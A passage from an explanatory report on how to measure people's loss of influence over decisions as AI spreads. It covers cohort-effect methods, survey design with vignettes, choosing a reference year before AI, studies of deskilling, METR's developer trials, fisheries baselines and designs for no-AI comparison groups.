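The oldest remedy is a **constraint**, an assumption that one effect is zero or that two neighboring groups are equal. In the example, the seemingly harmless assumption that people of 40 and 45 are alike assigns the whole rise to the calendar year. Assuming that two survey years are alike removes the period effect completely. *Time-to-event estimation of birth prevalence trends* describes an autism study whose method, according to a critic, could as easily have led to the opposite conclusion. A constraint is defensible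 only if the researcher has a good reason for it from outside the data.

Yang and Land proposed a hierarchical model that treats survey years and birth cohorts as settings that people belong to, much as pupils belong to schools. It estimates each setting's effect as a random departure from an average of zero. The model gives a single answer without requiring the researcher to choose a constraint, which led some researchers to think the problem was solved.

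*Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models* (Luo and Hodges, 2019) proves that random-effects models still impose a constraint. A model that treats only cohorts as random forces the steady trend across cohorts to zero. If a model treats both periods and cohorts as random, as Yang and Land's does, the result depends in an obscure way on how unevenly those effects vary.

Luo and Hodges demonstrated this with the happiness of 54,674 Americans surveyed between 1974 and 2014. When they treated cohorts as random, Americans seemed to have become less happy in the last decade of the survey, with little difference between generations. When they did not, happiness seemed steady over the years, and younger generations seemed less happy than older ones. A designer could therefore conclude from the same survey either that a change had happened to everyone or that it had happened only to a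 new generation.

Bell and Jones (2014), in *Another 'futile quest'?*, tested Yang and Land's model on simulated data and found that it could shift effects arbitrarily between age, period and cohort. They consider the model useful when researchers can assume there is no period trend. Defenders of the model reply that such simulations break its assumptions. They are right, but someone studying a possible decline can't assume that the trend they are looking for is absent.

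The **intrinsic estimator** picks one solution from all those that fit equally well, roughly the one with the smallest effects overall. *The Intrinsic Estimator for Age-Period-Cohort Analysis* (2008) explains and defends the method. Luo objects in *Assessing Validity and Application Scope of the Intrinsic Estimator Approach* (2013) that this choice is also a constraint, that it depends on how many age, period and cohort groups the researcher uses, and that researchers can hardly ever verify it. Luo, Hodges and colleagues found in *The Sensitivity of the Intrinsic Estimator to Coding Schemes* (2014) that the results also change a great deal with how researchers code those groups.

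Its defenders answered in *Playing with the Rules and Making Misleading Statements*, and some health researchers still use the method. But nothing about social change makes the solution closest to zero more likely to be true. Held and Riebler (2013), in *Comment on "Assessing Validity and Application Scope of the Intrinsic Estimator Approach"*, say it is a misconception that the problem is a shortcoming of current statistical methods and that a better method might fix it.

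**Bounds.** Fosse and Winship instead ask researchers to state a plausible range for one effect and calculate what it implies for the others. Suppose a survey scores people's control from 0 to 100, after correcting for the vignettes. The same people lose 1 point a year as time passes, and people of any given age score 1.5 points lower each year than people of that age did the year before. Writing *a*, *p* and *c* for the yearly age, period and cohort effects,

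*a* + *p* = −1

*p* + *c* = −1.5

If the designer believes that aging alone changes the score by between −0.3 and +0.2 points a year, the period effect must be between −0.7 and −1.2, and the cohort effect between −0.8 and −0.3. Both ranges are entirely negative, so there has been a loss over time as well as a difference between generations.

For the period effect to be zero, aging alone would have to lower people's scores by 1 point a year, or 50 points between the ages of 20 and 70. Readers who doubt the assumed range can judge whether that is plausible. A designer should publish the range and the reasons for it before seeing the results, because a wide enough range would allow almost any conclusion.

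Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Digital exclusion among middle-aged and older adults in China*, combined two of these methods. They used three national surveys with more than 217,000 observations to study which people aged 45 and over did not use the internet. In a hierarchical model, exclusion rose with age and fell over the 2010s, while differences between cohorts were less consistent. Zhang and Ma acknowledge that such a model can pull the cohort trend toward zero, so they also calculated bounds, assuming among other things that exclusion rises with age. A survey of control could use both methods, but should treat the bounds as the main result and the model as a supplement.

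### A survey about control over decisions

The survey should begin with events and ask for opinions later. A reasonable set of questions would be:

1. In the past three months, has an organization made a decision about your benefits, credit, insurance, job application or online account?
2. Did you think the decision was wrong? If so, did you object, or did you want to object but decide not to?
3. Did you reach a person who could change the decision? Did they change it, and how many days did that take?
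4. How much say do you have over decisions like this, from "no say at all" to "unlimited say"?
5. How much say do Ana, Ben and Carla have, on the same scale?
6. How much say should someone in your position have?

King and colleagues recommend asking the question about the participant before the vignettes, showing the vignettes in random order, and giving the people in them names that suit the participant's culture and sex. The sixth question measures expectations directly. The survey doesn't need to ask whether an AI system made the decision, since many people won't know. If the participant agrees, the agency can check both this and the reported outcome in the organization's records. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to the method, compares such checks to using public turnout records to validate what people say about voting.

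The agency could interview a new random sample of 4,000 adults each year. For a share near 50%, the margin of error would be about 1.5 points in one year and 2.2 points for the difference between two years. A loss of 1 point a year would take about three years to stand out from sampling error. The agency should interview extra people under 30, and weight their answers down in the total, so it can compare young adults from year to year.

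A panel of another 1,500 people, each staying for five years, would show how individuals change. In each member's last year, the agency could ask how much say they had in their first year and compare the answer with the one they gave at the time. The difference would measure how far memory and standards have drifted, and the agency should not publish it as a measure of lost control. Comparing the panel with new participants of the same age would show whether repeated interviews or dropouts have affected the results.

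The survey should take place at regular intervals and keep the same wording. In one of Zhang and Ma's surveys, the question about internet use changed after 2014. In another, they could use only three of eight rounds for the bounds because the others did not fit an even two-year spacing. To save money, the agency could show the vignettes to only some of the participants, but it has to start in the first year because it cannot find out in 2032 how people would have rated Ben in 2027.

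### Telling a real loss from lower expectations

A model of age, period and cohort effects can't by itself show whether a new generation has less control or merely expects less, because either could produce a cohort effect in the answers. The vignettes separate the two because they measure people's standards. The auditor's test from the previous section adds a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, as the bird records did in Yorkshire.

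| What has happened | People's rating of their own say | Ratings of the vignettes | Wrong decisions reversed in the auditor's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real loss, same standards | Falls | Level | Falls |
| Real loss hidden by lower expectations | Level | Rise | Falls |
| Higher expectations, no loss | Falls | Fall | Level |
| A remembered loss that did not happen | Level, though people say they used to have more | Level | Level |

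If lower expectations come from a new generation, the vignette ratings should rise mainly because young adults enter the sample with more generous standards. If everyone is getting used to the change, the same panel members will become more generous over time. Suppose 25-year-olds and 60-year-olds both rate their own say 3, but the younger group rates Ben's 4 and the older group rates his 3. The younger group then has less say by the older group's standard. The comparison should cover the same kinds of decisions for both groups, because young people apply for more jobs and older people deal with more pensions.

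Ratings from a single year can't show whether those young adults will keep their standards as they age. The agency can correct the series without knowing this, because the vignettes adjust each person's answer for their standards, whatever the reason for them. It can also avoid much of the identification problem by asking a narrower question. Fosse (2023) describes an approach that separates change within each generation from differences between generations without trying to isolate a pure period effect. For the control survey, that means reporting whether people born in 1997 have less say than they had in 2027, and whether 30-year-olds in 2037 have less say than 30-year-olds had in 2027.

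Sometimes the survey and the test will disagree in a way the table doesn't cover. People's corrected ratings might fall while the office still reverses as many of the test errors as before. This could be because the auditor writes better objections than most people, or because people no longer know they can object. The answers about those who wanted to object but didn't would help decide between these explanations. If that group is growing, the agency should treat the fall as a real loss, because a right of appeal gives people little influence if they have stopped using it.

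## Looking for a reference year before AI

Surveys and test objections can track human influence only from the year they begin. Measuring how much influence people had already lost to AI by then requires an earlier reference year, ideally one in which AI played no part. No such year exists for society as a whole, because computers took over different decisions at different times, some of them decades ago.

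### Four candidate years

In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the boom in deep learning, the method behind most current AI. By then, US lenders had used general-purpose credit scores for over twenty years, programs handled roughly half of US share trading, Facebook ranked the posts its users saw, and autopilots had flown airliners for decades. Lenders, exchanges and statistical offices kept good records of loans, prices and wages in 2012, but the trading records usually don't show whether a person or a program placed an order.

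In **2017**, researchers at Google published the transformer, the neural network design that most of today's language models use. The paper did not change who made decisions that year, and governments had already automated some decisions with much simpler software. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud using an automated system. When the state reviewed more than 22,000 accusations that no employee had checked, it found that 93% were wrong. Financial records improved just after 2017. Since January 2018, investment firms in the European Union have had to tell regulators whether a person or an algorithm was responsible for a trading decision.

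The argument for **2019** is that it was the last year before the pandemic. Courts and offices closed in 2020 and benefit claims soared, so staffing and appeal figures from 2020 and 2021 are hard to compare with those from other years. But 2019 was not a normal year everywhere. Until that November, Australia's government ran an automated scheme called Robodebt, which used averaged income data to demand money that many benefit recipients didn't owe. Almost any later Australian system for recovering benefits would look like a gain in human influence compared with 2019.

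ChatGPT appeared on November 30, 2022. Records from that year are the easiest to find, because most are digital and many offices have not yet deleted them. But a 2022 baseline leaves out more past automation than any earlier baseline would. A bank that had let software decide most loans since the 1990s would show almost no loss of human decision-making.

The choice of year hardly matters for some series. Kulveit and colleagues note that labor's share of US GDP has stayed at around 60% for over a century, so all four years would give a similar starting value. They also estimate that people have so far delegated only a small part of economic decisions to algorithms for trading, product recommendations and logistics. A late reference year therefore misses a great deal of the change in those three areas, though it may miss little in the economy as a whole.

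### Why 2022 works for text

A single reference date works fairly well for writing. Old documents don't change, they are usually dated, and before late 2022 few people used a tool that could write a convincing document for them.

Writers often compare text from before ChatGPT with low-background steel. Steelmaking uses large amounts of air, and after the first nuclear explosion in 1945, radioactive particles from the air ended up in new steel. Builders of sensitive radiation detectors therefore looked for older steel, some of it from sunken ships. According to *The New Pre-Nuclear Steel* (2025), the blogger Matt Rickard applied the comparison to AI in a 2023 essay about datasets that contain AI-generated text.

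The comparison is too optimistic, because the steel problem has largely gone away. Fallout has decayed since countries stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and Lab News' *Lab Babble* points out that modern steelmaking produces uncontaminated metal. AI-written text keeps accumulating, and the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* cites web data suggesting that AI now writes slightly more than half of new online articles. AI writing is also harder to detect reliably than radioactivity in steel, because detection software makes mistakes, so a document's date is often the best evidence that a person wrote it.

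Even for text, researchers choose different cutoffs:

| Source | Human-written period | Treatment of the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) | 2009–2018 | Stops four years before ChatGPT |
| *Why wordfreq will not be updated* | Up to 2021 | Stops permanently |
| *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) | January 2021 to November 2022 | Runs up to ChatGPT's release |
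| *Examining Linguistic Shifts in Academic Writing* (2025) | 2014 to November 2022 | Drops December 2022, when people were starting to adopt ChatGPT |

An early cutoff is safer for a collection that must contain no AI writing, since language models could already write passable paragraphs in 2020. But a late cutoff is better for measuring change, because style and subject matter also change for other reasons, and a gap of several years would mix those changes with the effect of AI.

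Finance and logistics changed too gradually for a single cutoff. UPS, for example, began giving US drivers computer-planned routes in the early 2010s, long after delivery companies had started using software for other tasks. A researcher would have to go back to the 1980s to find US lending without general-purpose credit scores. Banks, laws and customers were so different then that a comparison with today would reflect much more than the effects of automation.

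### A separate date for each domain

A designer can instead give each domain its own onset date, when software began to make or largely settle decisions that people used to make. The baseline is then the average of the few years before that date.

| Domain | Approximate onset | Surviving records |
|---|---|---|
| US consumer credit | 1989 | Mortgage applications and outcomes since 1990, but little on who decided |
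| US share trading | Late 1990s to mid-2000s | Trades and quotes, usually without who or what placed the order |
| Social media feeds | 2009 for Facebook, 2016 for Twitter | Many posts, but rarely the order in which users saw them |
| UPS delivery routes | Early 2010s | Company records, mostly private |
| Michigan unemployment fraud decisions | 2013 | Case files, appeals and court records |
| Published text | 2021 or 2022 | Journals, libraries and web archives |

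Using a common reference date instead of separate ones can reverse which institution appears to have changed more. Suppose people decided all of a bank's loans in 1988, 40% in 2022 and 30% in 2027. At a newspaper, people wrote every article until 2022 and half of them in 2027. From 2022 to 2027, the share of work done by people fell 10 points at the bank and 50 at the newspaper. But if each is measured from its own starting date, 1988 for the bank and 2022 for the newspaper, the bank's share fell 70 points, more than the newspaper's 50.

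The separate dates give a better account of the total loss, while the common date shows where people are losing influence now. An agency should publish both. It also needs a rule for setting the onset, or it could pick whichever date gives the smallest loss. One possible rule is to use the first year in which software settled more than a tenth of cases without human review.

### People never had full control

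A deeper objection is that there was no past period of widespread human influence to use as a baseline. Most people have never had much say over markets or bureaucracies, and many have had none. In 1970, people decided nearly every loan at a US bank, but the bank could legally refuse a woman credit because of her sex. The bank would have scored close to 100% on an indicator of the share of decisions made by people, although many of its applicants had no influence over those decisions. If credit scores later helped some of these applicants get loans, the indicator would record the change that helped them as a decline in human influence.

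Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies run by people have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide. But they argue that those societies still depended on people, so people kept some influence, and systems that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. If they are right, the past was safer in this respect, even if it was unjust in others.

Still, the past doesn't have to be ideal or untouched to serve as a baseline, as long as people measured it and kept the records, as they did for the climate of 1850–1900. To avoid hiding the people the old system excluded, an agency should report its staff's influence separately from the influence of the people their decisions affect, and break down the second figure by group.

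### Losing the ability to work without AI

An official who can't judge a case without an AI system has little basis for overruling the system, so human influence depends partly on unaided skill. The baseline for that skill can be lost, because once everyone in a profession works with AI, nobody can go back and test how well its members performed before.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. In late 2021, the clinics installed an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The study compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the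 installation and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

With the AI system on, the detection rate was 25.3%, about three points higher than the unassisted rate in the later period. It was also about three points lower than the doctors' earlier rate, although that difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Anyone who looked only at the later period would see only the increase. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI in this way. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to establish without knowing whether the doctors in those trials had already used AI.

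Something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists and almost doubled the number of examinations. The later patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The doctors may also have hurried, but the study has no data on how long they spent looking. The researchers argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. But doctors with that much experience are also unlikely to have forgotten how to recognize an adenoma in that time. If AI was the cause, they were probably paying less attention, which may be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

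A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of examinations in the first phase, 31.5% in the second and 30.0% in the third. The design is stronger than the Polish study's because the researchers planned it in advance and followed the same doctors throughout. Still, for the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. A study needs about 1,250 examinations in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 25%, and the experienced doctors performed fewer than that in every phase.

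Randomized experiments give clearer evidence of cause, but over much shorter periods. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 1,222 people. In the first, some people practiced fraction problems with an AI assistant and others without, and then everyone solved three more problems unaided. Those who had used AI solved 57%, compared with 74% for the others. However, the researchers had excluded people who did badly in practice, and weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people with an unaided test beforehand. Those who had used AI then solved 71%, compared with 77% for the others, a smaller gap but still statistically significant.

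How people use AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, those who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. People chose how to use the assistant, so this difference may not be an effect of AI. But *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a school experiment with nearly 1,000 students that assigned the tools at random and found a similar pattern. Students who had practiced with an ordinary chatbot scored 17% worse in an exam without AI than those who had never used it, but students who had practiced with a tutor designed to guide them did no worse.

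For newcomers, the problem is skill they never acquire. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 52 software developers did a coding task and then took a quiz about it. Lenharo's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) gives the average scores as 50% for those with AI assistance and 67% for the others. Developers who learn with AI from the start have no earlier performance of their own to compare against, much as young fishers have no memory of when fish were more plentiful.

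Software that isn't AI can also erode skill. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. By the time they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Even a test of unaided skill from before ChatGPT may therefore miss skills that people had already lost.

### Records to save now

Offices delete files when retention periods end and often fail to transfer old data when they change software. An agency that wants a baseline from before it adopted AI should therefore save some records now, even if it has not yet designed its indicator.

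**Staffing per decision.** The agency should save the number of decisions of each kind and the staff hours spent on them. Suppose ten officials decided 5,000 claims in 2019, and two officials now sign 20,000 a year. If each official works 1,600 hours a year, the time per claim has fallen from 3.2 hours to under ten minutes. The signatures look the same in both years, but the officials now have much less time to question a decision.

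Records of appeals and reversals should cover how many people appealed, how many succeeded and how long they waited, along with the total number of decisions. If privacy law requires the agency to delete individual files, the agency can still keep the totals for each group of people and type of case.

**Unaided skill.** The agency should test staff on a fixed set of cases before it installs an AI system, record how long they take, and later repeat the test without AI on cases of equal difficulty. If it has already installed the system, it can test people in offices that don't use it yet. Those offices may also serve later as a comparison group.

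Web archives preserve many published pages but not the letters in which citizens complained and officials explained their decisions. Agencies should save a sample of these letters, with personal details removed, and deposit copies with an outside library that records when it received them. This record is needed because AI can now write a convincing letter dated 2015, so the date on a letter is no longer enough to show when it was written.

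## Estimating what would have happened without AI

Comparing the present with a year before AI can't show how much of the change AI caused, because budgets, laws and habits would have changed anyway. That requires a counterfactual baseline, which is what the measure would be today without AI. Suppose an insurer's staff reversed 30% of disputed refusals in 2019 and reverse 15% now. If budget cuts alone would have lowered the share to 20%, AI accounts for 5 points of the 15-point fall. An analyst has to estimate that 20%, either by modelling it or by studying people who still work without AI.

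### Unfished biomass in fisheries

Fisheries scientists have long had to separate the effects of fishing from those of a changing sea. They usually judge a stock by comparing its spawning biomass, the total weight of fish able to breed, with what it would be without fishing. The traditional "static" value for unfished biomass is the average expected under the conditions in which fishing began. Dynamic unfished biomass is an estimate of what the spawning biomass would be this year if nobody had ever fished the stock.

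To estimate the size a fish stock would have reached without fishing, scientists fit a population model to data on catches and on the ages and lengths of fish. The model estimates how many young fish joined the stock each year, and how far that number was above or below what the adult stock would be expected to produce. The scientists then run the model again with no catches but the same yearly differences, so if young fish survived poorly for twenty years, the modeled unfished stock shrinks too.

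The choice determines whether the eastern stock of jackass morwong, a fish trawled off southeastern Australia, counts as below Australia's limit of 20% of unfished biomass. Penney, Bessell-Browne and colleagues (2024), in *Implementation of dynamic reference points and harvest strategies*, report that by 2017 the stock's dynamic unfished biomass had fallen to 28% of the static value. The stock itself was at 8% of the static value, or about 29% of the dynamic one.

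The official assessments used a cruder adjustment. From 2010, they assumed that the sea had become less productive in 1988 and lowered the unfished level by 70% from that year on. *Jackass Morwong (2023)*, by Emery, Liggins and colleagues, reports that the 2018 assessment put the stock at 30% of the unfished level and recommended an average catch of 270 tonnes a year. The Australian Marine Conservation Society later quoted this figure as 30% of the "pre-fishing population", but it was 30% of the lowered level, or about 9% of the original.

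The next assessment, *Eastern Jackass Morwong (Nemadactylus macropterus) stock assessment* (Day, Bessell-Browne and Curin Osorio, 2021), kept the 1988 adjustment and still projected that the stock would be at only 15% in 2022. It recommended a catch of zero. New data had shown fewer young fish joining the stock than the 2018 assessment had estimated. The stock is now classed as depleted.

Critics say that a model of this kind attributes any lasting shortage of young fish to the environment. If fishing harmed breeding in a way the model leaves out, the model would underestimate the unfished level and hide part of the damage. Penney and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on assuming the right relationship between adult and young fish. They found little overfishing of morwong between 1975 and 2017, whereas the 2021 assessment estimated that fishing had exceeded its target in 27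 of the previous 30 years.

NEFMC's *Key Literature Related to Dynamic Reference Points* (2026), a reading list for fisheries advisers in New England, summarizes several warnings. Klaer and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that blaming the environment lets managers "off the hook", and proposed scoring the evidence before accepting such an explanation. Turcotte and colleagues found in 2026 that dynamic estimates for cod in the Gulf of St. Lawrence collapsed after 1990. They warn that limits based on recent productivity make a declining stock look healthier than it is, and call this a form of shifting baseline syndrome.

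The environmental explanation can still be correct, in which case a static target may keep a fishery closed for a recovery that will never come. In 18 assessments from the US West Coast, the two measures mostly differed by less than 10%, though in one case they differed by 72%. Penney and colleagues recommend that major assessments report both. They also tested a compromise in which the target falls as the sea becomes less productive but the lower limit stays fixed.

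### Randomized comparison

Researchers studying AI can withhold it from some people or tasks at random, whereas fisheries scientists have no comparable option. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so the group without AI (the control group) shows what would have happened to the other group without it.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment conducted for METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. Sixteen software developers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years, listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The tasks took two hours on average. The researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task, with equal probability. Because the developers had defined the tasks beforehand, using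 AI could not inflate the results through longer code or work split into more pieces.

The measure was

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts a 38% cut. Anyone relying on a survey would therefore have concluded that AI sped up the work when it had slowed it down.

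The 19% figure applies to experienced people working on large, familiar projects with the tools of early 2025. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier trial at Google in which 96 engineers did the same complex task. It found that AI reduced the time they took by about 21%, though with a wide margin of error. Both results can be right, because an estimate of what would have happened without AI holds only for the people, work and tools studied.

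In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. It published the results in February 2026 but warned that they were unreliable (METR, 2026).

| Trial | Developers | Time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
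| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals are wide enough to include zero effect, but the main problem was that more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

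A trial can miss most of AI's effect if developers hold back the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, six would take nine hours each and four would take two hours each, so the total would fall from 100 hours to 62, a saving of 38%. If the developer keeps the four two-hour tasks out of the trial, the researchers see a drop from 60 hours to 54, a saving of 10%.

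METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate how much AI helped. It had also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have driven some people away. Some developers ran several AI agents at once or did other work while they waited, so they could not say how long a single task had taken. The change in task times with AI, from 19% longer to 18% shorter, probably reflects some real improvement in the tools, but nobody can tell how much.

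### Why the comparison group disappears

The same thing is likely to happen wherever people come to rely on AI, and higher pay would solve only part of the problem. People who agree to work without AI become less typical of their profession, and the work itself changes. Some of METR's developers had begun to choose different kinds of tasks because they had AI agents, so even the list of tasks was different from what it would have been without AI.

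The people in the control group also change. Suppose officials at a benefits office could check 20 claims a day before they had AI. Five years later they check 40 with it but only 12 without it, because they are out of practice and the office has dropped its old checklists. A trial in that fifth year would show that AI adds 28 claims a day, but the gain over an office that had never adopted AI and still checked 20 would be only 20. The trial correctly measures what would happen if the office lost its AI system tomorrow, but it overstates how much the system has increased output since it arrived.

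Eventually, nobody may be left who learned the job without AI. Several of the remedies METR is considering would delay this. Researchers could run shorter, more intensive trials at higher pay, or choose the tasks themselves so that participants can't hold any back. They could also assign each person to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. Participants would then have less room to select tasks but more reason to refuse, and the trial would need more of them to detect the same effect.

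### Projecting earlier data forward

When researchers can't find a control group, they can extend the trend from before AI and compare it with what happened. Kobak and colleagues did this in 2025 for biomedical abstracts. They borrowed the idea from studies of excess deaths, which compare the number of deaths in a pandemic with the number expected from earlier years.

For each word, Kobak and colleagues used its frequency in 2021 and 2022 to project its frequency in 2024. If a word appears in 1.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 1.1% in 2022, a straight line projects 1.3% for 2024. If the word then appears in 5.3%, the excess is 4 percentage points, which suggests that language models were used in at least 4% of abstracts. Words such as "delves" had become far more common than projected. Kobak and colleagues combined many such words and counted the abstracts that contained at least one of them.

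The result, cited in *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026), was that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. This is a minimum because an AI-edited abstract may contain none of the telltale words. The method needs no detection software or admission from the writers, but it assumes that nothing else made the same words more popular. That is reasonable when the use of hundreds of words jumps suddenly and they have little to do with any new research topic.

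A straight-line projection becomes less reliable each year. Small errors in the starting data grow as the line gets longer. If chance moves each year's frequency by about 0.1 percentage points, a projection from 2021 and 2022 has a typical error of 0.36 points in 2024 and 1.2 points in 2030. Language would also have changed by 2030 without AI, though not necessarily in a straight line.

AI also changes how people write and speak on their own. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite a study that found that words typical of AI writing have become more common in unscripted speech since ChatGPT appeared. Someone who picks up "delves" from a chatbot and later types it unaided adds to the excess-word count. Other writers delete the word because they know it looks like AI. An excess-word count for 2030 might still show that AI had influenced the language, but no longer how many abstracts AI had processed.

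A projection of human influence is most useful in the first years after an AI system arrives, and only if the earlier data series is long and steady. An office with just two years of appeal records could fit almost any trend to them.

### Comparing early and late adopters

Organizations seldom all adopt AI at the same time, so those that haven't adopted it yet can serve as a temporary control group. Suppose an auditor files test objections to wrong decisions at two benefits offices, North and South. North starts using AI in 2028, and South starts in 2030.

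| Office | Wrong decisions reversed in 2027 | In 2029 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 80% | 60% | −20 |
| South | 80% | 74% | −6 |

South's fall can't come from its own AI system, because it doesn't have one yet. If North would otherwise have fallen by the same 6 points, AI accounts for the remaining 14. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences:

effect = (change at the early adopter) − (change at the late adopter)

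The two offices can start at different levels, as long as their results would have changed by the same amount without AI. North may have bought an AI system because its backlog was already growing, in which case its results would have worsened faster than the other office's even without the system. Several years of earlier results would help to reveal this. Better still, the agency could choose at random which offices adopt AI first.

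Spillovers, the effects of AI on offices that have not adopted it, are harder to deal with. South's officials may paste difficult cases into a public chatbot, or struggle to handle many objections that claimants wrote with AI. If these spillovers caused 4 of South's 6 points of decline, then only 2 points would have happened without AI, and the true effect on North was 18 points instead of 14. Spillovers can also exaggerate the harm. If North's best reviewers move to South when the AI system arrives, South improves and North looks worse by comparison. Choosing offices in distant regions with separate staff reduces these problems, but it doesn't stop claimants from using AI.

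Analysts can make another mistake once South has also adopted AI. Suppose North falls another 10 points between 2029 and 2031 as its staff lose practice, while South falls 14. An analyst who uses North as the control group would conclude that AI caused only 4 points of South's decline. Some standard regressions for staggered rollouts make comparisons like this automatically. Using only offices that have not yet adopted AI as controls avoids the mistake, but this method stops working when the last office adopts AI.

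Comparing offices also misses changes that affect all of them equally. If AI leads a government to abolish a right of appeal everywhere, North and South lose it on the same day, so the difference between them stays at zero.

### When a counterfactual is the right comparison

A counterfactual is better than a past value for deciding whether AI caused a change and what to do about it. Suppose an office reversed 80% of wrong decisions in 2027 and reverses 50% in 2032, while the 2032 rate is 60% in a randomly chosen group of cases handled without AI. AI then accounts for 10 points of the 30-point drop. Withdrawing it would recover about a third of the loss at most, and the office should look for the causes of the rest in its budget, staffing or rules. Someone who compared 2032 only with 2027 might blame AI for the whole drop.

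For claimants, however, the loss is 30 points. Knowing that staff cuts caused most of the problem doesn't help them get a mistake corrected. Similarly, the morwong was at 8% of its old biomass whether trawlers or warmer water had removed the rest. An agency that published only the 10 points would make a large loss of influence look small, and it could shrink that figure further by neglecting the staff who work without AI.

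AI itself can also lower the baseline. If officials in the no-AI group have lost skill by using AI in their other work, the group's rate drops and the measured effect of AI shrinks. A fisheries assessment would make the same error if it attributed a decline in breeding to ocean conditions when fishing had caused it.

To track human influence, an agency should compare how often people can change a decision, not just what the decisions are. Liapis and Panagopoulos point out that when people accept AI wording that matches what they would have written anyway, a comparison with the counterfactual shows no change, even though the wording now passes through a machine. Similarly, a bank's AI system might refuse exactly the loans that its officers would have refused. The outcomes would match the counterfactual, but the officers might no longer be able to approve a loan the system rejects.

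An annual report could give all three figures: 80% at the fixed baseline, 60% in the no-AI group and 50% now. The drop from 80% to 50% shows how much influence people have lost, and the 60% figure helps to estimate how much of that loss is due to AI.

### Keeping some work free of AI

Agencies should set up small no-AI groups now, while they still have staff who are able and willing to work without AI. An agency could send a random 5% of its cases to officials who handle them without AI, and keep a few whole offices free of AI to limit spillovers. The officials should work this way for months at a time to stay in practice.

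The group can be small. With about 290 test objections in each group, an auditor has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between reversal rates of 80% and 70%. Detecting a difference between 80% and 75% requires almost 1,100 per group. If the agency assigns whole offices instead of single cases, it needs more objections, because cases from the same office tend to be similar.

The labor costs more than the test. In the earlier example, two officials sign 20,000 claims a year, and each claim took 3.2 hours before AI. Handling 5% of the claims without AI would take 3,200 hours, or two more full-time officials. That doubles the staff, but processing every claim by hand would take 40 officials. The added officials could also keep urgent cases moving if the AI system failed.

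METR's experience suggests some rules for running the group. Officials should not choose which cases they handle without AI, and the agency should pay them enough to make up for working more slowly. The agency should count each case in its assigned group, even if an official gave up or secretly used a chatbot. Otherwise the hardest cases will drop out of the comparison.

Comparing decisions made with and without AI is ethically difficult because one group may get worse decisions. When nobody knows whether AI helps or harms claimants, assigning them by lot is fair, provided that both groups have the same right to appeal and the agency tells people about the trial. Drawing lots is harder to defend once one method is clearly better. A hospital, for example, should not withhold a system that reliably finds cancers its doctors miss. In such cases, staff can record their own decision before seeing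 the system's answer, then decide again. Every patient still gets the better method, and the hospital learns what its doctors would have done without AI. This is a weaker test than using a separate group, because doctors may take less care over a first answer that they know they can revise.

The agency should set a date for reviewing the trial and decide beforehand what difference in harm would end it early. It should also publish how many officials refused to join and how many members of the group had used AI elsewhere. When those numbers become too high for a fair comparison, the agency should stop calling the group's results a counterfactual. The results from the earlier years will still be valid, and officials couldn't collect them later.

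## Setting a required level of human control

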